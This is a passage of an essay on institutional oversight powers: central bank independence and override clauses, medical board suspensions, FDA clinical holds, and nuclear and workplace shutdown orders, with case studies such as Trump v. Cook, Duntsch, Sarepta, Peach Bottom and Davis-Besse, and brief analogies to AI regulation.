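Governments can't easily bind themselves, because the parliament that passes a rule can repeal it. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed instead appointing a central banker who cares less about output than society does and leaving that person alone. A banker who gives output a weight of λ = 1/3 produces inflation of 1%. Society, which gives output a weight of λ = 1, has a loss of 1² + 3² = 10.

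| Arrangement | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Extra output | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding promise of zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9 |
| Promise believed, then broken | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| No believable promise | 3% | 3% | 0% | 18 |
| Rogoff's banker, λ = 1/3 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 10 |

A banker who cared only about inflation (λ = 0) would match the binding promise, but one who also gives some weight to output, though less than society does, can do better when the economy suffers shocks. Suppose that, after people have formed their expectations, some event moves output up or down by 2%, with equal chances. The banker with λ = 0 ignores it, and society's loss averages 13. The banker with λ = 1/3 lets inflation move by half a point, which reduces the change in output to 1.5%, and the loss averages 12.5. A banker with society's own λ of 1 reduces the change further,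 to 1%, but brings back average inflation of 3%, and the loss averages 20.

The argument's weak point is k. If the policymaker does not want output above its normal level, k is zero, and so is the inflation that the model predicts. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, objected that in his experience central bankers did not aim for output above that level. He may well be right about central bankers, but a government six months from an election has more reason to aim for it. Money and Banking's *A primer on central bank independence* (2015) makes the related point that keeping inflation low sometimes takes highly unpopular decisions. Blinder's objection therefore weakens the model as a description of central banks more than it weakens the model's case for keeping ministers away from interest rates.

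Another objection is that a government tempted to inflate can undo Rogoff's remedy by appointing a banker with λ = 1 or dismissing the one with λ = 1/3. The remedy works only if the banker's job is safe and the government cannot easily give the banker orders, so the rules for appointment, dismissal and override matter at least as much as the grant of independence.

### What the evidence shows

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known test in 1993. They compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988, using scores for how independent each central bank was. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and inflation of about 3% a year. Italy, Spain and New Zealand, near the other end of the scale, averaged more than 7%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, as expected from the model, in which the extra inflation improves neither.

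Sixteen countries is a small sample, and their scores depend on what one counts as independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that independence "has several possible definitions". A more serious problem is that independence may not have caused the low inflation. Germans' memory of the hyperinflation of the 1920s might have kept inflation low under any central bank, and might also have led them to create an independent one. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial industry, which dislikes inflation, explains both independence and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little once they allowed for factors such as a country's openness to trade and its past inflation.

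Later work has given the original result more support. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in 2010. They found signs that journals had favoured positive results, but a real effect remained after they corrected for this.

Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) studies one country over time instead of comparing several. He collected records of personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, and used Richard Nixon's well-documented pressure on the chairman, Arthur Burns, to distinguish pressure from ordinary conversation. He found that pressure to cut rates raised prices strongly and for a long time, without any lasting benefit to output. The method relies heavily on one president and one chairman, but it gets around Posen's objection better than the older studies do, because the country and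 its financial industry stay the same while the pressure varies. The results also suggest that legal independence does not protect a bank whose chairman gives way in private.

### Override clauses

An independent central bank can be badly wrong, and some laws let the government overrule it. The British and Australian clauses both let the government direct the bank, but they attach conditions.

In Britain, section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The Treasury must first consult the Governor, then issue the directions by a formal order, which must go before Parliament. The order takes effect at once, but lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. The 28 days do not include long adjournments,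 so a government that acted at the start of the summer recess could control interest rates for well over a month before Parliament voted. The section does not forbid a second order when the first expires.

While an order is in force, the Bank's duty to maintain price stability is suspended. This is fair because the Bank would otherwise have to answer for results the Treasury had chosen.

Australia's power is older. According to CPSA's *Section 11 keeps the Reserve Bank's economic wizardry in check*, an article from a pensioners' group, a Labor government created it in 1945 and a Liberal one kept it in 1959, when it set up the Reserve Bank of Australia. The procedure in section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act, in the wording from before a reform that took effect in 2025, ran as follows:

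1. If the government and the Bank's board disagree about whether a policy serves the people of Australia, the Treasurer and the board try to reach agreement.
2. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement of its position.
3. The Treasurer may recommend a different policy to the Governor-General, who acts on ministers' advice and may impose it by order.
4. The Treasurer tells the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy, and the Bank carries it out.
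5. The Treasurer puts the order before both Houses of Parliament, with the government's explanation and the board's statement.

The free legal database AustLII has this older text, *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy*. It is looser than the British clause because it requires no emergency, vote of approval or expiry date. Its main restraint is publicity, since the Treasurer has to disagree with the board in public, alongside the board's account of the dispute, and take the blame if the policy fails.

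An official review recommended in 2023 that Australia abolish the government's power to override the Reserve Bank, and the government at first agreed. The Australia Institute's *RBA Reform Bill* (2024), a think tank's submission on the bill, argued that an override does not reduce the Bank's independence and simply makes disputes transparent. Late in 2024, Parliament passed a reform that created a separate Monetary Policy Board but kept the override. Section 11 of the *Reserve Bank Act 1959*, as in force from March 2025, still covers differences of opinion with the government.

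No government in either country appears to have used its power, but the clauses can still be useful. Susanne Lohmann extended Rogoff's model in 1992 by letting the government overrule the banker at some loss to itself. Debelle and Fischer note that the bank in her model reacts proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

The earlier numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the banker has λ = 1/3, the public expects inflation of 1%, and an override would cost the government 5 units of loss, through market panic and embarrassment in Parliament. A shock then cuts output by 2%. The banker allows 1.5% inflation and the government would prefer 3%, but overruling the banker would reduce the loss by only 4.5, so the government leaves the decision alone. If the shock is a cut of 6%, the banker would like 2.5% inflation and the government 5%. An override now gains 12.5, which is well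 worth the cost. A banker who understands this will go to about 3.4%, just far enough to make the override not worth using. (To keep the arithmetic simple, this holds expectations at 1%. In the full model the public would expect slightly more inflation, because it knows that the banker may give way.)

The clause therefore restrains the government in ordinary times and the bank in extreme ones, without being used. Its effect depends on how difficult it is to overrule the bank. If there were no difficulty, the government would do it whenever it liked and inflation would go back to 3%. If it were impossible, the country would be left with whatever the banker wanted, even in a depression. The conditions in section 19 and section 11 matter because they determine how hard it is to overrule the bank, which is also why such clauses might serve as a pattern for AI law.

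Publicity may not always make an override politically damaging. In September 2024 the Australian Greens offered to support the reform bill if the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, used section 11 to force a cut in interest rates. Chalmers refused, but another treasurer might have seen a public order as a way to win over voters angry about their mortgages. Britain's requirement of an emergency offers some protection, but the Treasury itself judges whether one exists, and a government with a secure majority can usually win both votes.

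### The dispute over dismissing Federal Reserve governors

American law has no comparable override for interest rates. A president who wants them lower can argue in public, wait for vacancies on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, or try to dismiss governors who disagree. The seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove one only "for cause".

No president had tried to fire a Federal Reserve governor until August 2025. On August 20, William Pulte, a federal housing official, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Less than half an hour later, Donald Trump posted that she must resign, and on August 25 he announced that he had fired her. Cook denies the fraud and says Trump's real aim is to force borrowing costs down. She sued, and the lower courts kept her in office.

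The US Supreme Court did the same in *Trump v. Cook* on 29 June 2026, by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the government's claim that only the President can judge what counts as cause. He held that courts may review the reason, and that it must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. A governor must also have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before being dismissed. Roberts explained that without such limits a President could use any past misstep as a pretext for dismissal, and governors who knew this would have it in mind when they voted. The same worry arises in Britain over a Home Secretary who could dismiss chief constables alone.

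Roberts also gave a historical version of the commitment argument. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless, and it concluded that it had to give the power to create money to someone else.

On the same day, the Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Sherman's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that the Court discarded a 1935 precedent and held that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, even if Congress has legislated otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception for now. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.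 The majority based the exception on the independence of the country's first national banks, and added in a footnote that it might not cover new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

Under these rulings, if Congress created a board to oversee AI developers, the President could probably dismiss its members at will, because AI regulation has no obvious precedent from the 1790s. The board might be independent of the companies, but it would have little protection from the White House.

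Cook's position is still unsettled. The Court did not decide whether the alleged fraud was sufficient cause, and it noted that the President could try again. In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" and called her to a White House hearing in early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its members are his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. The administration later moved the hearing to 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’* (2026). ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook's lawyer replied on 17 November that she would not attend, and called the committee a façade for a decision already made. The administration has threatened to go ahead without her.

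A hearing before the President's own appointees may satisfy the requirement of notice and a chance to respond, but it is unlikely to restrain him much. A court's later review of his reason is a stronger protection, though still a limited one. A judge can examine the mortgage documents but cannot easily establish that the President's real concern was interest rates. Under the British or Australian clause, a government that wanted lower rates would have to say so in its order.

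## Medical boards and clinical trials: stopping a doctor or a study without treating the patient

A central bank's committee makes one decision every few weeks for a whole country, while a doctor may make thirty in a morning, each for a different patient. No overseer could guide all those decisions with a single target like 2% inflation. Most countries instead have a medical board that decides who can work as a doctor and can stop a dangerous one, but does not choose anybody's treatment.

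### What a board may do, and why it stays out of treatment

Doctors need a medical board's licence to practise, so the board has an approval power. It also investigates complaints, and if it finds a doctor at fault, it can attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or strike the doctor off. In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC) registers and investigates doctors, and the separate Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service (MPTS) runs the tribunals that hear serious cases.

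A board may not tell a doctor to operate on a particular patient or to prescribe one drug instead of another. Part of the reason is that the doctor has examined the patient and can change the plan within the hour if a fever rises, while the board reads the notes months later.

The other reason is that a doctor has a duty to act in the interests of the patient being treated, whereas a board looks after the public and might accept a worse result for one patient to get better results for many. The English Court of Appeal relied on the doctor's duty in *Re J* (1992). A judge had ordered doctors to put a severely brain-damaged infant on a ventilator if he needed one to survive, although they thought ventilation would be wrong for him. The appeal judges cancelled the order. Lord Donaldson said that forcing doctors to treat a patient against their clinical judgement would make them break their basic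 duty to that patient.

The argument from knowledge has limits. A doctor who withholds a proven treatment for heart attacks does not know better just because he has met the patient. Boards therefore publish general standards and ask doctors afterwards to justify departing from them, which is operational responsibility in Patten's sense. The argument from duty would hold even if the board knew as much as the doctor, because patients need to know that the person choosing their treatment is working for them.

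### Suspending a doctor before the facts are settled

A full disciplinary case can take more than a year, and a dangerous doctor could hurt many people in that time. Section 41A of the *Medical Act 1983* therefore allows interim orders, in these steps:

1. The GMC's side refers the case, and the MPTS must arrange for a tribunal to consider it.
2. The doctor gets an opportunity to appear and be heard before the tribunal makes any order.
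3. The tribunal asks whether an order is necessary to protect the public, or is otherwise in the public interest or in the doctor's own interests.
4. If so, it may suspend the doctor or impose conditions, for up to 18 months.
5. A tribunal must review the order within six months and at least every six months after that. Once three months have passed since the last review, the doctor can ask for an earlier one, and new evidence can prompt a review at any time.
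6. If the GMC needs longer than the order allows, it must ask a court, which can add up to 12 months at a time. The court can also end a suspension early.

No one has to prove at any stage that the doctor did something wrong. In *GMC v Hiew*, a 2007 case about an extension, the Court of Appeal held that the judge should decide only whether the allegations justify keeping the order in place, not whether they are true. An innocent doctor can therefore lose 18 months of work, and the order can be extended any number of times. The main protection is that other people must repeatedly agree to continue the order. The British Treasury's power to direct the Bank of England similarly depends on Parliament's agreement, though it lapses much sooner.

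Texas lets its medical board move faster. A panel of three board members can suspend a doctor without warning if they find a "continuing threat to the public welfare", which state law defines as a real danger to patients or the public. The doctor gets a hearing as soon as practicable afterwards. The suspension lasts until the board takes further action, with no fixed maximum length. Acting before a hearing saves the days or weeks it takes to arrange one, but the panel may hear only one side.

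### Conditions that come close to direction

A British tribunal can let a doctor keep working under such requirements as it "think[s] fit to impose", which allows almost any requirement. A ban on spinal surgery is a partial halt, because the doctor can still do all other work in whatever way seems best. A requirement to have a colleague in the room for intimate examinations stops the doctor from doing them alone, but the doctor still makes the medical decisions.

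Supervision goes further, because a surgeon who may operate only when a senior colleague has agreed to the operation and is present no longer has the final decision about any patient. On the choice test this is nearly a direction. But control passes to the colleague, who can also examine the patient and owes the patient the same duty. The tribunal has replaced the surgeon's judgement with the colleague's rather than its own, so both reasons for keeping boards out of treatment still hold. An order to treat back pain with physiotherapy before surgery would be different, because the tribunal would be choosing treatment for patients it had never seen.

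However, a doctor who must be supervised cannot practise if no hospital will provide a supervisor. The condition then has the same effect as a suspension, which the tribunal may not have intended.

### A surgeon the Texas board stopped too late

Christopher Duntsch began operating as a neurosurgeon near Dallas in 2011. The journalist Laura Beil later counted 37 patients he had operated on over roughly two years, 33 of whom were injured during or after surgery. Two of his patients died in hospital.

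One of them, Kellie Martin, died in March 2012 after a routine back operation. Her hospital let Duntsch resign the following month and did not report him to the national database that hospitals consult before they take on a doctor. In July, at another hospital, he operated on Floella Brown, who suffered a stroke and later died. The next day, while Brown was still alive, he operated on Mary Efurd. Robert Henderson, the surgeon who tried to repair the damage to Efurd, found screws in her muscle instead of her bone, and he complained to the Texas Medical Board.

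The board suspended Duntsch on 26 June 2013, eleven months after Efurd's operation. Sixteen days before the suspension, he had operated on Jeff Glidewell, injuring an artery and the oesophagus and leaving a sponge in Glidewell's neck. The board revoked Duntsch's licence that December. In 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring Efurd, and he received a life sentence.

Irwin Zeitler, who chaired the board at the time, told Beil that complications are not unusual in neurosurgery. He said the board had not wanted to rush to judgment and had needed to establish a pattern of injuries, which took until June.

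Waiting for certainty before suspending a surgeon may be a mistake, even when the early evidence is weak. Suppose, for illustration, that one surgeon in 1,000 is dangerous and seriously injures half of his patients, while a competent surgeon injures one in fifty. If the board looks at one operation and finds a serious injury, the chance that the surgeon is dangerous is only about 2%. Two injuries in two operations raise it to 38%, and three in three to 94%. A board that wants to be sure will wait for the third injury, but after the second, the next patient already has about a one-in-five chance of serious injury, ten times the normal risk. Suspending a surgeon to protect patients during an investigation should therefore require less certainty than striking him off.

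The calculation assumes that the board knows how many operations went well. A board receives complaints only when something has gone wrong, so two injuries in two operations look the same to it as two in a hundred. To tell them apart, it needs the hospitals' records, and the first hospital had kept quiet. A power to halt is of limited use to an overseer without good enough scrutiny to know when to use it.

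### Boards run by the profession

A board can also stop people who are not dangerous. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. From 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service for which they charged less than dentists did. Most of the complaints behind the letters were about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers.

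The board could not issue binding orders to people outside the profession and would have had to go to court. But its letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, and the teeth whiteners stopped offering the service. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, took action against the board. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the Commission. It held that when active members of a profession control its board, the board is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of decisions, be able to veto them, and not compete in the market.

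Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that states had staffed such boards with practitioners for over a century. He had a point, since it is mostly dentists who can tell whether a bad result was the dentist's fault. Boards leave treatment to doctors because doctors know more, and that is also a reason to fill the boards with doctors. But doctors on a board may be reluctant to stop a colleague and too willing to stop a competitor. Britain's medical tribunals include lay members for this sort of reason.

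### The clinical hold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop medical research before any product exists. A company or researcher who wants to test a new drug on people, called the sponsor, must first send the agency an application with the plan and the safety data. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay a trial or suspend one already running.

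The 30-day window combines features of an approval power and a halt order. The sponsor must submit evidence in advance, as for a licence, but the trial goes ahead if the FDA does nothing. An understaffed agency therefore cannot delay research simply by failing to review the file, though it might let a dangerous trial through for the same reason.

For the earliest trials, known as Phase 1, the main grounds for a hold are:

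- the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the researchers are not qualified to run it;
- the brochure that informs them about the drug is misleading, wrong or incomplete;
- the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks.

In later phases, the FDA can also halt a trial if its design clearly cannot meet its objectives. The ground about missing information is the most interesting one for AI. It lets the FDA halt a trial when the sponsor has not supplied what the agency needs to judge the risk, without having to show that the drug is dangerous. This shifts to the sponsor much of the burden of proof that an overseer usually bears when ordering a halt.

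Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold. It can impose the hold by telephone, with a brief reason, and must send a written explanation within 30 days. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the agency has another 30 days to lift the hold or explain why not. Here, if the FDA does not reply, the trial stays stopped until the agency says it may resume. A sponsor who disagrees can ask for reconsideration, but only within the agency. No independent tribunal decides, as one does under section 41A, and a hold has no maximum length. After a year on hold, the FDA may declare the application inactive.

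The sponsor normally decides how to fix the problem, though sometimes it has little choice. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives the example of a trial in which everyone receives the drug at the same time, although it might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. The obvious fix is to stagger the doses, so when FDA puts a hold on the trial for that reason, it comes close to telling the sponsor to do so. The sponsor may have more choice in another of the examples, where the drug breaks down chemically during the trial, because chemists may have several ways to stabilise it.

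A hold can also affect treatment. Patients already in a suspended trial should come off the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety, so a patient the drug was helping may lose it because of an order about the study.

### Sarepta: a request and an order on the same day

Under federal rules, FDA officials may comment on a clinical trial at any time, but their comments are "solely advisory" unless they come with a clinical hold. For medicines already on sale, the agency often relies on requests, and in July 2025 a company refused one.

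Sarepta Therapeutics makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it, and in June Sarepta stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. A 51-year-old man then died in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, which was for a different disease but used the same type of virus to carry the gene.

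On 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's trials for that other disease on clinical hold, which the company had to obey, citing an unreasonable and significant risk to participants. The same day, the agency's leaders asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys voluntarily. Sarepta (2025) called this an "informal request" that it had first heard about through the media. It said it would keep supplying patients who could walk, because its data showed no new danger to them.

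Three days later Sarepta gave way and announced that it would pause all American shipments from the close of business on 22 July. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, called the decision voluntary and painful, and said it was necessary to keep a productive working relationship with the FDA. Sarepta needed the agency's agreement on new safety wording for Elevidys, and its shares had fallen by more than 35% on the day of the request, according to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025).

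On 28 July the FDA said that shipments could resume for patients who can walk. It had concluded that Elevidys did not cause the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. But Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* pointed out that the agency did not address the three deaths that had led to the request, all of patients who could not walk. A letter to families from Erler (2025), *Sarepta To Reinstate Shipment of ELEVIDYS to Ambulatory Patients*, confirmed that the pause would continue for everyone else. In November the FDA approved a label that limits Elevidys to patients who can walk and carries the agency's strongest warning, and it required a follow-up study of about 200 patients.

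WBUR explained that the agency made an informal request because forcing a drug off the market can take months or years, and companies almost always comply when asked. A commentator in BioSpace's *Sarepta’s Future Increasingly Uncertain as FDA Eyes New Study for Elevidys* likewise said that withdrawing a full approval would require formal notice, an opportunity for a hearing and perhaps litigation.

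That is true of permanent withdrawal, but the FDA can act faster on biological products, which include gene therapies and vaccines. It may suspend a licence if it has reasonable grounds to believe both that grounds for revoking it exist and that there is a danger to health, according to FindLaw's *Suspension of license* (2025). An archived FDA procedures manual, *LICENSE REVOCATION OR SUSPENSION*, describes suspension as immediate.

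The agency used this power a month after the Sarepta dispute. On 21 August it asked whether Valneva would voluntarily suspend distribution of its chikungunya vaccine, Ixchiq, and the company gave no sign that it would, according to an FDA memo. The agency suspended the licence the next day (FDA, 2025). In January 2026 Valneva asked the agency to revoke the licence (FDA, *BIOLOGICS LICENSE VOLUNTARY REVOCATION*, 2026).

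So the FDA could probably have tried to suspend Elevidys too, but it would have had to argue that the therapy endangered patients who could walk, and the deaths gave it little evidence of that. A request didn't have to meet any legal condition, and it also blurred who was responsible. Ingram said that people with Duchenne were "losing muscle daily". If a boy missed his infusion during the pause, the FDA could say that the company had stopped voluntarily, and the company could say that the FDA had left it little choice. With a suspension, the FDA would have had to take responsibility for the decision and defend its reasons.

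Requests are still useful because they are quick and avoid a legal fight if the company agrees. But Valneva's case suggests they work best when the overseer can follow a refusal with an order, as the FDA did within a day.

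## Nuclear, aviation and workplace safety: stopping an operation without running it

Safety inspectors can often issue the kind of order that the FDA used on Valneva, and some can do so on the spot. A British inspector who thinks a rusted staircase on an oil platform is dangerous can close the staircase that day. Regulators of nuclear plants and airliners can also stop an operation, and like safety inspectors, they mostly leave running it to the people they oversee.

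### The operator's prime responsibility

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards that many countries adopt. The first of the ten principles in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) gives whoever runs a nuclear plant the prime responsibility for its safety. The operator cannot pass this responsibility to anybody else, and a company that runs a plant without a licence still has it. The regulator still has plenty of power under the same principles, since a plant may start up only after the operator has satisfied the regulator that its safety measures are adequate.

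Prime responsibility is therefore compatible with approval powers and halts, but it fits badly with directions. If a regulator tells a plant to run a pump at a certain speed and the pump fails, the operator can say that it obeyed. The regulator then has to investigate a failure that its own instruction may have caused, which gives it a reason to prefer another explanation. Operators who expect the regulator to make the choices may also stop looking for faults themselves, even though they are on site day and night and the regulator usually isn't.

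Reactor designers use several independent barriers, so that one failure does not cause a disaster. An advisory group to the IAEA applies the same idea to institutions, treating a strong operator, a strong regulator and other strong interested parties as separate safeguards. If the regulator made the operator's decisions, the two would no longer be separate safeguards.

The argument about blame also applies when a regulator approves a plant or decides not to stop it. The regulator may later want to defend that decision, which is one reason some countries give accident investigations to a separate body.

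### Prohibition notices

Section 22 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 lets an inspector serve a prohibition notice on anyone whose activities, in the inspector's opinion, involve a risk of serious personal injury. The employer need not have broken any law. The notice must state this opinion and specify what creates the risk, and it forbids the activity until the employer has fixed the problem. It can take effect immediately, and ignoring it is a crime. The Act calls the ban a "direction", but under the choice test it is a halt, because the employer chooses how to remove the risk. An employer with a dangerous staircase, for example, can repair it, replace it or stop using it.

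Under section 24, the employer can appeal to an employment tribunal. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, which gives an employer time to correct a breach of the law. A prohibition notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal decides otherwise, so the employer usually has to stop the prohibited activity before the appeal is decided. An inspector cannot withdraw a prohibition notice that took effect immediately, even if he changes his mind.

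In April 2013 inspectors visited a Chevron platform in the North Sea and decided that corrosion had made the stairs and walkways to the helicopter deck unsafe. One of them tested a panel by hitting it with a fire axe. They served a notice, and Chevron appealed. That July the company had the metal removed and tested, and all of it passed the British Standard strength test except the panel the inspector had damaged. The tribunal cancelled the notice. The inspector objected that the tribunal should have considered only what he knew, or could have known, at the time.

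The Court of Appeal had taken the inspector's view in an earlier case, reasoning that an inspector may be right to act on a fear that later proves groundless. Lady Black (2018) disagreed on behalf of a unanimous Supreme Court in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited*. She held that the appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion, so the tribunal may use later evidence to decide whether the danger existed. Cancelling the notice is no criticism of the inspector, who often has to act urgently on incomplete information. She thought inspectors might even feel freer to serve notices if they knew a tribunal could correct a mistake.

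An inspector can act on fairly weak evidence because someone else will examine the facts properly afterwards. But the correction may come late, as it did for Chevron, where the report that cleared the stairs was dated March 2014, eleven months after the notice. A halt can also damage a company's reputation and its chances of winning contracts, as Black acknowledged, and a successful appeal does not give back the lost time.

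### Halting a nuclear plant

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) works mainly through the 36 standard conditions in a nuclear site licence. Under many of them, as ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out, the operator must make "adequate arrangements" for matters such as training and emergencies, and ONR may ask to approve them. Once ONR has approved the arrangements, the operator needs its approval to change them, so the operator writes its own rules but ONR can stop it from weakening them.

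Condition 31 lets ONR order an operator to shut down any plant, operation or process. Condition 30 covers routine stops for inspection and maintenance. ONR's *LC30* requires the operator to shut the plant down on schedule unless ONR agrees to a longer operating period, and it lets ONR require its consent before a restart.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can change, suspend or revoke a licence by order. It rarely needs to order a shutdown, because the licence itself specifies when the operator must shut down. For example, an operator that finds a leak in the vessel or pipes holding the reactor's pressurised cooling water must shut down within 36 hours. The NRC issued only one enforcement order to shut down a working plant between its creation in the 1970s and 2004.

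### Peach Bottom, 1987

That plant was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. On 24 March 1987 the NRC heard that operators had been sleeping in the control room; the information came from a tip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. A week later the NRC gave the Philadelphia Electric Company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), staff had slept or neglected their duties on various shifts for at least five months, and managers either knew or should have known. An NRC official later testified that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once dozed at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

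The NRC had already tried milder measures. In June 1985 an inspector saw an operator who appeared to be asleep, and the NRC called the company to a meeting. A year later it criticised complacency at the plant and proposed another fine. The company paid $485,000 in penalties over Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987, according to a federal review, *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*. That was probably too little to change much at a company selling the output of two large reactors.

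The order left Philadelphia Electric to work out the remedy, which it had to submit to the NRC for approval. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) describes what followed. In its first plan, the company blamed poor leadership at the plant and slowness at head office, among other things. The NRC suspended its review in October 1987 because the plan did not deal with the company's inability to find and correct its own problems. In the next version, the company said that corporate management had "failed to recognize" how serious the problems were becoming. The company also reorganised its nuclear staff. The NRC accepted the revised plan in October 1988. In April 1989 it voted 3–0 to let the plant restart (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

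By then the NRC had even influenced how the company described its own failings. It had not chosen the new managers or designed the new structure, and the company could have proposed different ones, so the order still counted as a halt under the choice test. But an operator that loses money every day has a strong incentive to guess what the regulator wants and offer it.

### Davis-Besse, 2001–02

Fourteen years later the NRC came close to issuing a second order. In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in several nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a cracked nozzle breaks off, cooling water escapes. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio,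 wanted to wait until the plant stopped for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

NRC staff drafted a shutdown order and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. At the end of the month they told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade them not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official later called the company's measures "window dressing", and the agency learned that the operator would have other duties.

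On 7 March 2002, after the plant had shut down, the company found a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel's lid. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had given way and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

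*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined why the NRC had held back. It found that officials thought they needed direct proof of a leak before they could shut the plant for breaking its licence. But they could not get that proof without shutting the plant to look. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The FDA avoids this problem in drug trials because it can impose a hold when a sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risks.

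The NRC also had no procedure for deciding whether to shut a plant. Its staff borrowed one for licence changes, which has five safety principles, and concluded in September 2001 that Davis-Besse met only one. GAO found no record of how FirstEnergy's offer had changed this conclusion. The NRC did not send the company a written assessment until a year after agreeing to the delay.

Some officials relied on a risk calculation. The NRC put the chance that a nozzle would break and cause a serious leak at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying these gives a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC's guidance generally rules out licence changes that add a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year or more, so GAO considered the risk unacceptable. The NRC (2004) replied that the reactor would run for only about seven more weeks, which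 reduced the added risk for the year to roughly 1 in 200,000.

Under the NRC's method, a plant can be too dangerous to run for a year but safe enough to run for another seven weeks. A shorter exposure does carry less risk, but an operator could ask for another seven weeks when the first seven were over, and each request would look reasonable by itself. Both risk estimates were also too low, because neither allowed for corrosion.

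The NRC's Inspector General was harsher in December 2002. He concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would act. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected both findings in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He wrote that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that the delay raised no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute the claim about money. The NRC had to defend its decision on the shutdown even though it had not told FirstEnergy how to run the reactor.

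Meserve had a good point that the seven-week delay made little difference, since the hole would also have been there on 31 December. The NRC's more serious failure was not noticing that the lid had been corroding for at least four years. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid off the plant's air coolers 28 times. The acid also clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and rust collected in their filters. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember them, and said that he would not have thought them important anyway. The NRC rated the plant a good performer and therefore inspected it less.

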